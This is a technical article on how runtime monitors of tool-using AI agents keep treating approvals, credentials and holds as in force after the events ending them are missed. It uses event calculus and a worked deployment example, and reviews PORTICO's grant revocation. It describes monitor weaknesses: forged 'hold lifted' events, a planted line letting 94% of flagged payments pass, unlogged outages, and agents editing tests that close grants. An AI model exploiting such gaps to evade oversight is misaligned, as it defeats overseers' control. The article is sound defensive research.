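# Stale Fluents in AI Agent Monitoring: When the Event That Ends a State Is Missed

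## How a monitor turns events into standing facts

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It can read mailboxes, edit files, move money or deploy software, and it chooses which calls to make and in what order. A monitor is a program that checks the agent's actions against a rule, either during the run or afterwards. For example, a rule might forbid deployment without approval. To apply it, the monitor must determine whether an approval is in force at the moment of deployment. An approval is a standing fact, which means that one event begins it and another ends it. If the monitor receives the record of the first event but not the second, it keeps treating the approval as in force. Logicians call a fact that can change over time a fluent, and a stale fluent is one that the monitor still treats as true after it has ended.

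The monitor reads a trace, the time-ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitoring program that had no access to the model's internal reasoning. They wanted a monitor with a memory of earlier events because single calls rarely look harmful. A deletion is dangerous when no one approved it, for example, and the delete call alone does not show whether anyone did.

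Before MonPoly checks a run, a translation step sorts the agent's tool calls into event types and drops any that don't fit. In one recorded run, the agent searched a database, read from it, confirmed a deletion and then carried it out. The translation step dropped the search and the read, and recorded the other two calls as an approval followed by a destructive action, so MonPoly reported no violation. Another run included an export but no approval, and MonPoly reported a violation.

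### The rule of inertia

The event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot (1986), in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*, introduced, is a logic for getting from events to standing facts. It takes a list of what happened and when, together with a description of what each type of event does, and it yields what is true at any given time. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, offers a homely case: if eating makes me happy and I eat at 12:00, then I am happy at 12:05. In Shanahan's simple version of the calculus, the rule amounts to this:

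```
fluent F holds at time NOW if
    some event at a time S initiates F, where S < NOW
    and no event at any time U terminates F, where S < U < NOW
```

A fluent holds if an earlier event initiated it and no event has terminated it since. Under a companion rule, a fluent that is true from the start holds until an event terminates it.

The inequality signs matter in an implementation because they determine whether a fluent still holds at the exact time of the event that terminates it. In Shanahan's version it does, while in Kowalski's (1992) *Database Updates in the Event Calculus* it has already ended. If a log rounds its times to the second, a withdrawal and a deployment can have the same timestamp, and the two versions then produce different results for whether the approval was in force.

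Kowalski also shows how a program can apply the rule with little computation. To find out whether a fluent holds at time *n*, the program looks up the latest event before *n* that initiates it. If there is none, the fluent does not hold. Otherwise, the program looks up the latest event, up to and including *n*, that terminates the fluent. If that event came after the initiating one, the fluent does not hold. If it came earlier, or if the search finds no terminating event, the fluent holds. Stale fluents arise from this last case, where the program takes an empty search result to mean that the fluent holds.

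Inertia is the assumption that a fluent keeps its value until an event changes it. Without it, the logic needs a separate statement for everything an event leaves unchanged. Shanahan illustrates this with a well-known puzzle in which someone loads a gun, sneezes and shoots. Unless the logic includes a statement that sneezing does not unload guns, it does not follow that the victim dies. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a run, and it would be unworkable to write down for each one that it leaves every approval, credential and hold as it was.

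*Incremental Event Calculus for Run-Time Reasoning* (Tsilionis, Artikis and Paliouras, 2022) describes a system that applies the event calculus to live data streams, including ships' position signals. One of its fluents is the "communication gap", which begins when a ship stops transmitting its position and ends when it starts again. The system matches each beginning with the first ending after it and records the time between them as the gap. If the message reporting the restart never arrives, the system continues to record a gap even though the ship is transmitting again.

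### The light that stays on

Temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with the order of events and states, arrived at nearly the same definition. Giannakopoulou and Magee (2003) brought fluents into it so that engineers could state properties of a system's condition when their model of the system contained only actions. Magee and Kramer (2015), in *Logical Properties*, a set of lecture slides, define a fluent by three things: a set of initiating actions, a set of terminating actions and an initial value, which is false unless the author says otherwise. No action may belong to both sets. Their example is a light:

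```
SWITCH = (on -> {off, power_cut} -> SWITCH).

fluent LIGHT = <{on}, {off, power_cut}> initially False
```

The first line describes how the switch behaves. Someone turns it on, then either someone turns it off or the power fails, and the cycle can start again. The second line defines the fluent LIGHT. "On" makes it true, and either "off" or "power_cut" makes it false.

Now suppose someone forgets about power cuts and defines the fluent as `<{on}, {off}>`. If "on" is followed by "power_cut", LIGHT becomes true at the first event and stays true by inertia after the second, because "power_cut" no longer ends it. If nobody touches the switch again, LIGHT stays true forever. If somebody does, LIGHT is wrong until they next turn the lamp on, and it becomes false again only at the "off" after that. The monitor is wrong even though the trace is complete and records the power cut in the right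 place.

A second model on the same slides has this gap. In it, LIGHT ends only with "off", a separate fluent POWER ends with "power_off", and the power can go off while the light is on. Magee and Kramer attach the assertion `[](LIGHT -> POWER)`. The box means "at this instant and every later one" and the arrow means "implies", so the assertion is that the power is on whenever the light is on. The sequence "power_on", "on", "power_off" breaks it, because POWER becomes false while LIGHT stays true. In a real room, the lamp would have gone dark when the power went off, so the assertion would have held.

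A second fluent can catch some omissions of this kind. Magee and Kramer also define a fluent DARK, with the two sets swapped and an initial value of true. If DARK includes "power_cut" but LIGHT doesn't, both fluents are true after a power cut, and a one-line assertion that they never overlap will find the mistake. The assertion won't find it if the author left power cuts out of both fluents.

### What inertia takes for granted

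A program can treat the phrase "no event has terminated it since" only as a statement about the trace, not about the world. Kowalski and Sergot handle the word "no" with negation by failure, a logic programming rule that counts a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. They point out that this is a form of the closed-world assumption, which is that the program's knowledge is complete. Applied to a trace, the rule treats any event that nobody recorded as one that did not happen.

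The opposite policy is an open-world assumption. As the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes it, failing to prove a statement leaves open whether it is true, because the program does not know everything. A monitor that made this assumption could never conclude that an approval is still in force, because an unrecorded event might have ended it. To give verdicts at all, a monitor has to treat some of its records as complete, and its builder must decide which ones.

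Shanahan separates the assumption into two defaults, which helps in finding faults. The first is that no unexpected events occur, and the second is that events have no unexpected effects. The first fails when a withdrawal never reaches the log, and the second fails when the terminating set omits the power cut. Better logging fixes only the first failure, while the second needs a better rule. Shanahan's full version of the calculus also lets a rule author exempt a fluent from inertia after a particular event. For example, after someone spins the cylinder of a loaded revolver, the logic derives neither that the gun is loaded nor that it is not.

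Kowalski and Sergot, who introduced the event calculus, consider a record in which a university hires Jack as professor, and later hires him as professor again, with no departure in between. Some unreported event must have ended the first appointment, but their initial rules cover only reported endings. In an example from Kowalski, Bob gives a book to John, and later Mary gives the same book to Bob. Under the plain rule, John and Bob both then have it. One repair is to infer a missing event in which John parted with the book. Another is to let any event that starts an incompatible fact also end the old one, so that John's possession lasts until Mary's gift.

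Both repairs are sound, but they depend on a later event that contradicts the old fact and is recorded. If a state ends and no such event is recorded, neither repair can correct the old fact. Kowalski mentions in passing that one might also limit how long a fact persists to a period reasonable for that fact, which would require a clock but no contradicting event.

### The release example

Consider a software team that lets an agent deploy a release. The team has an approval A17 for the deployment, a credential K3 issued for the job, and an incident hold H2, which forbids deployments while engineers look into a fault. The monitor keeps one fluent for each, all initially false:

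```
approved(A17) = <{approval given},    {approval withdrawn}>
exists(K3)    = <{credential issued}, {credential deleted}>
held(H2)      = <{hold placed},       {hold lifted}>
```

The day then goes as follows.

| Time | What happens | In the trace? | Monitor holds true | True in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The release manager gives approval A17 | yes | A17 | A17 |
| 09:05 | The credential service issues K3 | yes | A17, K3 | A17, K3 |
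| 10:00 | An engineer places incident hold H2 | yes | A17, K3, H2 | A17, K3, H2 |
| 11:00 | A cleanup job deletes K3 | no | A17, K3, H2 | A17, H2 |
| 12:00 | An engineer lifts H2 in another system | no | A17, K3, H2 | A17 |
| 13:00 | The task closes | yes | A17, K3, H2 | A17, arguably |
| 15:00 | The manager withdraws A17 and no log entry results | no | A17, K3, H2 | none |
| 16:00 | The agent deploys | yes | A17, K3, H2 | none |

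At 16:00 the monitor lists all three fluents as true, but all three are false. The credential has been gone for five hours and the hold for four. The approval ended an hour ago, or three hours ago if it covered only the task that closed at 13:00. The monitor applied the rule of inertia correctly to every event in the trace, so these errors are not the result of a malfunction. They also have opposite effects, since A17 permits the deployment and H2 forbids it.

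The trace contains the closing of the task, but the monitor ignores it because the terminating set for `approved` lists only a withdrawal. The closing therefore corresponds to the power cut. The other endings in the table (the deletion of K3, the lifting of H2 and the withdrawal of A17) are in the terminating sets, but those events never reached the trace.

### Three ways to write "approved"

Unlike the fluent for A17, many rules about approval have no ending. The difference can be a single operator, which is easy to miss. Kekatos and colleagues use three forms that a builder is likely to encounter.

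The simplest operator is "once", written as a black diamond or `ONCE`. It becomes true when an event occurs and never becomes false again, so it has no terminating set. Their rule for destructive actions uses it to require that, for every object *a*, a destructive action on *a* comes only after an earlier approval for *a*. No event in the scheme takes an approval away. The keyword list that sorts their tool calls includes "revoke" as a destructive action that itself needs approval.

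The second form uses "since". Their example comes from an invented log of a smart building, in which a thermostat setting above 28 is a violation unless the building is in maintenance mode:

```
setpoint(z,v) AND v > 28
  AND NOT ((NOT maint_off()) SINCE maint_on())
```

`A SINCE B` is true when B happened at some point and A has held at every step after it. The inner part therefore means "maintenance came on and has not gone off since", which is the event calculus rule in different notation. For the release, the rule becomes `(NOT withdrawn(A17)) SINCE approved(A17)`.

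The third form uses a time window. With times in hours, `ONCE[0,24] consent(o)` is true if consent for *o* came within the last 24 hours. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu explain in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* that the current timestamp minus the past event's timestamp must fall inside the bracketed interval. Kekatos and colleagues tested the formula on a short log with consent at hour 0, exports at hours 12 and 48, fresh consent at hour 50 and an export at hour 60. MonPoly reported only the export at hour 48. The researchers wrote the log by hand because none of the three agent benchmarks they examined records real timestamps, so the test shows that the formula works but not how often old consent causes trouble in practice. Ordinary fluents have no clock and change only when an event occurs, so Uchitel (2005) added timed operators to fluent temporal logic in *Fluent Temporal Logic for Discrete-Time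 Event-Based Models*.

Applied to A17, the three forms give these answers. The true answer is "no" in every column.

| Form | What ends it | 16:00, as it happened | 16:00, if the trace had the withdrawal | 10:00 next day, as it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ONCE approved` | nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| `(NOT withdrawn) SINCE approved` | a recorded withdrawal | yes | no | yes |
| `ONCE[0,24] approved` | 24 hours passing | yes | yes | no |

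"Since" is the only form that responds to a withdrawal. The window is the only one that eventually ends the approval when the withdrawal is missing from the trace, but it also ignores a withdrawal that the trace does contain. A builder can combine the two as `(NOT withdrawn) SINCE[0,24] approved`, which ends at the withdrawal or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. The length of the window is a separate decision.

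The combined form still returns "yes" at 16:00, and more sophisticated logic would not change that. If the day had been identical except that the manager never withdrew A17, the trace would match the real one entry for entry, so any formula that takes only the trace as input must return the same answer in both cases. The same argument applies to the deleted credential and the lifted hold. A better terminating set could have used only one event in the trace, the task's closing at 13:00.

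## Listing what can end each state and what the trace misses

In the release example, three of the four endings the monitor missed never reached the trace, so a builder has to start from the systems that manage the approvals, credentials and holds. The first step is to list every way each fluent can end and, for each ending, who or what causes it, which system records it, how late the record arrives, and whether the monitor receives it.

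The issuing service's documentation is a good place to start, because it often lists endings that few people would think of. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* lists nine for the access tokens that let a program act on a GitHub account. The user, the owner of the app that holds the token, or the owner of an enterprise account can revoke it. A token also stops working when it reaches its expiry date, when it goes unused for a year, or, by default for one type of token, after eight hours. GitHub revokes a token that someone pushes to a public repository, and it revokes the oldest one when an app creates more than ten for the same user and permissions. Anyone who finds a leaked token can also report it without identifying themselves, and GitHub will revoke it.

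According to GitHub, a user "may" see an `oauth_authorization.destroy` entry in the security log when a token expires or someone revokes it. Having one event type for these causes simplifies monitoring, but "may" does not guarantee that an entry will appear. A builder can check by ending a few test tokens in different ways and looking for the entries.

Some reasons for ending a credential arise outside the issuing service. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of how agents get permission to act, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) list events that should lead an organisation to revoke an agent's access, including a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a removed tool and a change of prompt or model. They also distinguish revocation from deletion, since a suspended identity still exists but cannot act. `exists(K3)` could therefore still be true after the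 credential stops working. If the rule depends on whether K3 works, the builder needs a different fluent with a longer list of endings.

The column for lateness matters even when the monitor eventually receives every record. CloudTrail, Amazon's service for recording activity in a cloud account, delivers its logs about five minutes after a call on average. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* adds that this time is not guaranteed. If someone deleted K3 at 15:58, the record would probably arrive after the deployment at 16:00.

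### Why an ending goes missing

To find out why a monitor missed the end of a state, it helps to choose an ending known to have happened and check whether the system where it happened recorded it, then whether the monitor received that record, because the fix depends on how far the record got.

Some endings produce no event anywhere. If A17 permits a single deployment, it has served its purpose once the agent deploys, but no service records this. Surapani and colleagues note the same problem with credentials, which may still be valid after the task is complete. One symptom is that approvals that began and never ended accumulate. Asking the approval service doesn't help, because it also lists A17 as valid. The builder has to decide which event in the trace best matches what the approver meant, such as the deployment or the closing of the task, and add it to the terminating set.

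The manager's withdrawal at 15:00 also left no log entry, but it changed the approval service's own data. *Reasoning about modern datacenter infrastructures using partial histories* (Sun, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a system's state from its history, the sequence of changes that led to that state, and points out that occasional reads of the state cannot reconstruct the history. For A17, a read at 16:00 would show that the approval was gone, but not whether it had been in force at 14:00.

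Sun and colleagues describe a bug of this kind in software for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. A controller was supposed to free a program's storage once it detected that the program had been marked for deletion. When the marking and the deletion both happened between two of its reads, it never detected the mark and never freed the storage. A monitor that polls the approval service could fail the same way if it checks for the label "withdrawn" on an entry the service has already removed. The monitor should also treat a missing entry as an ending.

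In other cases a process outside the trace ends the state, as the cleanup job did with K3. The system of record has an entry for the change, but the agent's trace has none because the agent made no call. A process the agent starts can also end a state without leaving a record in the trace. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, does not pass its telemetry settings to the programs it launches. If the agent runs a script that deletes credentials, the trace may show that the script started but not what it deleted. The usual sign is a later call that fails for no recorded reason. Lifting a hold causes no such failure, so the first sign may be an engineer asking why the monitor flags a permitted deployment. Feeding the other system's log into the trace or querying that system directly fixes the problem.

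An event can also be lost in transit. Sun and colleagues cite a Kubernetes scheduler that missed the deletion of a machine and kept trying and failing to place work on it. Numbering events can reveal such losses. Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, lists an `event.sequence` field on every Claude Code event. If the counter rises by one each time, a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an event is missing, but not what it was. If the last event in a run is lost, there is no later number to reveal the gap.

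A monitor can also read events in the wrong order. CloudTrail's log files do not list events in any specific order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*. Suppose a manager gives an approval at 9:00 and withdraws it at 9:02, but the monitor reads the withdrawal first. It has no approval to end yet, and when it then reads the approval, it starts a state that no later event will end. Sorting by event time fixes this, provided that the monitor waits long enough for late records. A restart can have a similar effect if the monitor reloads its fluents from an old copy, which can bring back an approval that it had correctly ended. In another bug that Sun and colleagues describe, a machine restarted, got its list of what to run from a server with an out-of-date copy, and started a program that had already moved elsewhere.

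Sometimes the monitor receives the event that ends a state but cannot match it to that state. When a GitHub user withdraws an app's authorisation, every token under it stops working. If the log entry identifies only the authorisation and the monitor has only the token's name, it cannot connect the two. The trace then contains an ending with no matching start, and the token has no recorded ending. Counting unmatched endings is an easy way to detect this, and a table that links each authorisation to its tokens fixes it.

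Loose matching is no safer. Kekatos and colleagues recognised approvals by fragments of tool names, and the fragment "ack" also matched unrelated tools for the messaging app Slack, so their rules recorded approvals that nobody had given. After they fixed this and a second error, which counted read-only tools as approvals or payments, their rules caught 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%.

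Expiry is the most common implicit ending. The state ends after a set time, whether or not anyone records it. If the event that issues K3 includes an expiry time, the monitor can use a clock to work out when K3 expires. If it doesn't, the monitor can't rely on the standard for a default. OAuth 2.0, which many services use to grant programs access, has no binding rule on when refresh tokens (long-lived credentials that a program exchanges for short-lived ones) expire, according to *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body.

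Some implicit endings depend on other credentials. Google allows 100 refresh tokens per account for each client program, and creating one more invalidates the oldest "without warning". To track this, the monitor would have to count every token issued for that account and client, including those that other copies of the program requested. Google also lets administrators limit a user's session to between 1 and 24 hours. When a session expires, the program's next call returns an error, and a field in the error can distinguish this from a revoked token. A monitor should treat such an error as a terminating event, because it may be the only one in the trace.

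The remaining cause is that monitoring was off for a while. Anthropic's documentation describes two ways this can happen in Claude Code. A repository's settings can turn off a stream of telemetry unless a higher-priority setting prevents it. And if the script that supplies login details for the export fails, the receiving system gets nothing until the script works again. Unlike the other causes, this one removes every type of event from the trace at once. Claude Code emits a count when a session starts, so a session known from another source but missing that count may have gone unmonitored.

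*Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) deals with monitors that pause to save computing time. They mark the gap in the trace, and when monitoring resumes they use peek events, which are low-overhead readings of part of the program's state, to narrow down what that state could be. An agent monitor can do the same by reading the status of A17, K3 and H2 after an outage. It may also be able to recover the missing events. AWS, for example, keeps the past 90 days of account activity visible even after a customer stops or deletes a log.

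### The inventory for A17, K3 and H2

The team in the release example might fill in its inventory as follows. The entries assume that the credential service writes to CloudTrail and that the incident system has its own log. Monitoring outages have no row of their own because they affect every row.

| Fluent | How it can end | Who or what ends it | Where the record is | Delay | Does the monitor receive it? | Why the ending is missed |
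|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A17 | Withdrawal | Release manager | Approval service, as a changed status | No log entry | No | No event |
| A17 | Task closes | Task owner | Trace | Seconds | Yes | Not in the terminating set |
| A17 | Approved release goes out | Agent | Trace, as a deployment | Seconds | Yes | No event for "approval used" |
| K3 | Deletion | Cleanup job | Credential service's log | About 5 minutes | No | Outside process |
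| K3 | Expiry | Clock | Credential service, as a date | None | Only if the issuing event includes the date | Implicit |
| K3 | A newer credential displaces it | Any program that requests one | Credential service's log, under the new credential | About 5 minutes | Only for the agent's own requests | Implicit |
| K3 | Revocation after a leak | Security staff or a stranger | Credential service's log | About 5 minutes | No | Outside process |
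| H2 | An engineer lifts it | Engineer | Incident system | Seconds | No | Outside process |
| H2 | The whole incident closes | Incident lead | Incident system, under the incident's number | Seconds | No | Outside process, and the number would not match H2 |

As built, the monitor would act on none of these nine endings. Most of the repairs in the table are modest. Two rows need only a change to the rule for A17, and one needs an expiry date on the event that issues K3. Five more need new feeds from the credential service and the incident system, plus some extra bookkeeping for displaced credentials and closed incidents. For the last row, the withdrawal, the team must either get the approval service to log it or read the status.

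The team can never be certain that the inventory is complete. When a credential fails for a reason that no row explains, the team should add a row for it. It should also review the inventory whenever the agent gets a new tool, because the tool may end an existing state in a new way.

### What a trace must carry

To match an ending to its beginning, a monitor needs to know which fact each event concerns, when it happened and what it changed. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in an agent's trace, after finding that existing benchmarks leave many of them out. If the approval service had logged the withdrawal of A17, a record with those fields might look like this:

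```
timestamp     15:00
actor         release manager
tool          approval service
action        withdraw
object        the release
recipient     (none)
source        approval service log
approval_id   A17
session_id    run-52
state_before  approved
state_after   withdrawn
trust_domain  internal service
```

The `approval_id` field connects this record to the grant at 09:00. If the manager had also given approval A18 for the same release, a record without the field would not show which of the two had ended. If the deployment record also has the field, the monitor can check that the agent relied on A17. The schema has no equivalent field for credentials or holds, so K3 and H2 would have to go under `object`, and every system would have to write them the same way.

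With `session_id`, the monitor can match each approval to its run and end the approval when that run closes. This is right only for approvals meant to cover one run. Claude Code's telemetry has a field for how a decision was made, and Anthropic lists "user_permanent" and "user_temporary" among its values. These would help a monitor choose the right terminating set. The conversation ID in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared telemetry vocabulary still in development, could serve as the identifier.

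A `timestamp` lets the monitor use time windows and expiry dates and sort events from different systems. It must give the time when the event happened. Storing the arrival time too is useful, because a builder can then fill in the inventory's delay column with measured differences between the two times instead of guesses. The schema has no field for arrival time, expiry date or sequence number.

The pair `state_before` and `state_after` can reveal an ending that the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor records H2 as true and receives a new event, "hold placed", whose `state_before` is "no hold". Someone must have lifted H2 before the new hold was placed. The repair for Jack's two appointments needs a second beginning, but this one works with any later event that reports the state of the same object. Claude Code already has one such event, which Elastic lists as `permission_mode_changed`, with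 the mode before and after. If one of these events ends in a mode and the next starts from a different one, the trace is missing a change.

This check misses an interruption if the manager withdraws A17 and gives it again before the next event, because `state_before` is then "approved", which matches the monitor's record. When the check does detect an ending, it shows only that the ending happened between two events.

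Recording more endings in the trace also gives an attacker more events to forge. A false "hold lifted" would allow a forbidden deployment. Kekatos and colleagues tested a related attack on a rule that flagged payments to unknown recipients. They planted a single line that made the attacker's account look like a known one, and the rule then passed 94% of the payments it had flagged. When they accepted only answers to lookups the agent had made, the figure fell to zero, with no loss of detection. An incident system's messages don't answer a lookup, so for H2 the monitor would need another way to establish where a message came from. It can record the message's origin in the `source` and `trust_domain` fields.

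### What no field can record

Kekatos and colleagues argue that the schema takes little extra work to fill in, because the software running the agent already has every field when it calls a tool. This holds best for the agent's own calls. The manager, the cleanup job and the engineer who lifts H2 act outside that software, so it writes no record of what they do.

They also caution that the fields are necessary but not sufficient. A benchmark's `approval_id` column will stay empty if the user never gets a turn to approve anything. Similarly, withdrawals will be missing unless someone provides a way for them to enter the trace.

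If the team adopts all twelve fields and changes nothing else, the day's trace will have fuller records of the same five events, but still no records for 11:00, 12:00 or 15:00. The state pair on the deployment describes the software before and after the release, so it doesn't show the withdrawal either.

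## Approvals that outlast the task they were given for

In the release example, adding the task's closing at 13:00 to the terminating set for A17 takes one line, but that may be wrong, and the trace is the same either way. If the manager approved whatever deployments the task required, A17 ended at 13:00. If the task was only to prepare the release, and the manager approved a deployment for later that day, A17 was still in force and a deployment at 14:00 would have been allowed.

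### Why completion is hard to observe

Deciding whether a task is complete usually takes judgement, because someone has to compare the result with what the user wanted. In some products a model does this. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, part of the documentation for the code editor VS Code, describes an Autopilot mode in which the agent works until it determines that the task is complete. In an experimental version, a second, smaller model decides after each turn. A monitor could log either model's verdict as an event, but the event would record only a judgement that the task is complete, and in the first case that judgement comes from the agent being monitored.

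Work can also continue after the main agent has stopped. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a sub-agent may keep working after its parent changes the plan, and that a queued message may outlast the approval it was queued under.

An unexpired token doesn't show that an approval still applies, because the token's expiry date doesn't change when the task ends. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, mentions stored credentials that grant access long after the user meant them to lapse.

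### Signals that can stand in for completion

Because a single event rarely marks the end of a task, a builder has to pick a substitute. Any substitute can end an approval too early, which makes the monitor flag permitted work, or too late, which leaves the approval stale.

| Signal | Too early when | Too late when | Who can declare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket closed | Someone closes it before the deployment | The work is finished but the ticket stays open | The ticket system, if the agent can't close tickets |
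| Tests passed | The tests cover only part of the work | An unrelated test keeps failing | The monitor, if it ran the tests itself |
| Session ended | The user stops for the night and resumes the next day | One session covers several tasks | The program that runs the agent |
| User's next request | The user is adding a detail to the same task | The user sends nothing more | The user, if the message says that the old task is over |
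| Use count reached | A failed attempt counts as a use | The agent never performs the action | The service that performs the action |

For A17 the use count is the most natural choice, because the manager approved one deployment. But uses can be hard to count. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two sub-agents, each with a limit of one, so together they can buy two. An agent may also buy two items if it retries a purchase that timed out, because the first attempt may have gone through. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared count from which each agent reserves its use before it acts, and an identifier that stays the same across retries. If the outcome of an attempt is unknown, the reservation should stay in place until the service confirms it.

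A builder can also combine several signals. An approval that ends at the first signal will end too early more often, and one that waits for all of them will end too late more often.

### How coding agents store approvals

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They ask for permission often enough that their makers let users save the answer. According to the vendors' documentation, some of these approvals last much longer than others.

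| How long the approval lasts | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| One call | Claude Code, VS Code, Copilot CLI |
| Until the session ends | Claude Code (file edits), Copilot CLI |
| The session, including after a resume | VS Code |
| Future sessions in the same repository | Claude Code (shell commands), Copilot CLI |
| Future sessions more generally | VS Code ("Always Allow"), Copilot CLI (web domains), Codex (shell commands) |

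None of these ends when a task does. Even "session" means different things in different products. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that a session approval can still apply when the user resumes the session, and that closing the window does not withdraw it. GitHub says that Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, asks for approval again after the user resumes a session. A monitor that treats the end of a session as the end of an approval would therefore be right for Copilot CLI but wrong for VS Code.

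The longer approvals remain in effect well after the task that prompted them. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user chooses not to be asked again about a shell command, Claude Code saves the rule in a settings file and applies it to later sessions anywhere in that repository. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes such commands to a file in the user's own settings so that future runs can skip the prompt, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. A 2026 study of eight production coding agents, mainly about attacks, also found that some stored approvals persist across tasks and sessions.

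Saved approvals cause a second problem for a monitor that reads one session at a time. If the user approved a command last month and the agent runs it again today, today's trace shows the command but not the approval, so a monitor that starts with every fluent false will wrongly report a violation. The monitor should load the saved approvals at the start of each session and use them as initial values.

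The monitor also has to notice when a user removes an approval. In Claude Code, a user can delete a rule while the agent is working, and the deletion takes effect at the next tool call. In Copilot CLI, one reset command revokes everything the user allowed during the session and clears the saved tool approvals for the current location, so the monitor has to end many fluents in response to a single event. To remove approvals saved for another location, GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* tells users to edit the settings file by hand. That edit happens outside the agent's trace, so the monitor needs to watch the file.

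### PORTICO: approvals with a stated ending

A system doesn't have to guess when an approval ends if the end condition is set when the approval is given. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which does this for coding agents. It sits between the model and its tools and controls which calls go through.

PORTICO starts from a task contract, which someone writes before the run. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start and what it may never use. It also contains grant rules, which set out what else the agent may request, and closure rules, which name the events that end each grant. Here is a shortened contract for a task that adds a timeout setting to a program:

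```
from the start: src/api.py              (read, write)
                tests/test_api.py       (read, write)
on request:     src/serialization.py    (read, write)
                tests/test_serialization.py (read)
    until:      tests_pass, subgoal_complete or phase_exit
never:          notes/packaging.md      (read)
                requirements.txt        (write)
                any network host
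```

Each grant is a fluent, and the "until" line is its terminating set. The first of the three events to occur ends the grant.

To register one of those events, PORTICO requires a test result from a process it launched itself, a change of phase from the software that runs the workflow, or a decision from an authenticated person. If the model writes "subgoal complete", PORTICO logs the words as untrusted text, and this does not close or extend a grant. The contract also lets the agent read the serialization tests but not edit them. This is sensible wherever passing tests end a grant, since an agent that can edit the tests can influence when they pass.

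When PORTICO grants a request, it issues a handle, a reference such as `g0001:r1` that the model must use to reach the file. PORTICO's own records tie the handle to one task, one file, the permitted operation and an epoch, which is the period during which that grant is open. It then applies this test to every call:

```
permitted(call) =
    no general ban covers the call
    AND the current phase of the task allows it
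    AND (the contract allowed it from the start
         OR its handle belongs to an open grant)
```

Once a closing event arrives, PORTICO removes the handle from the options it shows the model and rejects any later call that uses it. The agent can't reopen the grant by asking again. Reopening it requires a new trusted event, such as a human approval or a new phase, which produces a new handle.

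In the timeout task, the agent has to pass the new setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`. The run goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with the API file, its tests and the command that runs them.
2. It tries to read the packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests access to the serialization file. A grant rule matches, so PORTICO opens a grant and shows the new handles at the next step. The request itself reads nothing.
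4. The agent reads the file through one handle and edits it through another.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO closes the grant before it considers the agent's next call.
6. The agent tries an old handle. PORTICO refuses, because the grant has ended.
7. The agent tries the packaging notes again, and PORTICO refuses again.

The last two refusals have different causes. The agent's permission to use the serialization file had ended, but it never had permission to read the packaging notes. A monitor should record the cause of each refusal, because only the first involves a stale approval.

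### What the PORTICO experiments show

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that started with the same permissions and issued the same grants at the same turns, but never revoked them. In ten runs, both systems completed the task and stayed within the contract. When the agent tried to use the grant again after it should have closed, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts and the other system permitted all 10. In a separate test of writes through old handles, PORTICO carried out none of the 6 forbidden writes, while the other system carried out all 6. Six runs with a live model, covering file changes, Git and network requests, had the same result.

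The design nearly guarantees these results, since revocation is the only difference between the two systems. Santos-Grueiro describes the test of six writes as a check that the protocol works as specified, and treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a system can complete every task and stay in scope while leaving every temporary approval open. It doesn't show how often agents reuse old approvals in ordinary work.

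The guarantee also holds only if every tool call passes through PORTICO and PORTICO correctly identifies what each call will do. If a call is already under way when its grant closes, the system must check the handle again just before the call takes effect. The contract must also be correct. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put the packaging notes among the files the agent could request, PORTICO granted access and the violation followed. Revocation does not erase the model's memory, so the agent may still have the contents of a file it can no longer open.

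Closing grants can leave tasks unfinished. In a supplementary test on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model setup, while the system that never revoked grants completed all 42. PORTICO stayed within the contract in every case. Santos-Grueiro attributes the lower completion rate to contracts that closed grants too early, contracts with no trusted way to reopen them, and models that didn't ask for a new grant. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long it takes to write a contract.

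A monitor that only reads a trace can't issue handles, but it can use the same kind of terminating set. The approval record for A17 might read:

```
approval:  A17
covers:    one deployment of this release
until:     the deployment succeeds,
           the release task closes,
           or the manager withdraws approval
reported by: deployment service, ticket system, approval service
```

With this record, the monitor would end A17 at 13:00 and flag the deployment at 16:00, even though the withdrawal never reached the trace. If the manager wanted the approval to outlast the task, they could delete that line at 09:00, because they know then how long they mean it to last and the monitor's builder doesn't.

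### Approvals that survive a change, and approvals that never applied

Events other than the end of a task can also undermine an approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each, the product did something that the user's approval or the owner's policy did not cover, and the vendor has since fixed the fault.

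In five of them, the approval stayed in effect after a fact it depended on changed. In one OpenClaw case, a user could approve the command `sh ./script.sh`, and the approval would still work after someone rewrote the script. In two other OpenClaw cases, the approved command later ran a different program, or the approved folder later pointed somewhere else. In a fourth case, a queued action ran after the owner had tightened the policy. In the fifth, a Cursor user approved an entry for an external tool server, and a later edit changed the entry's command.

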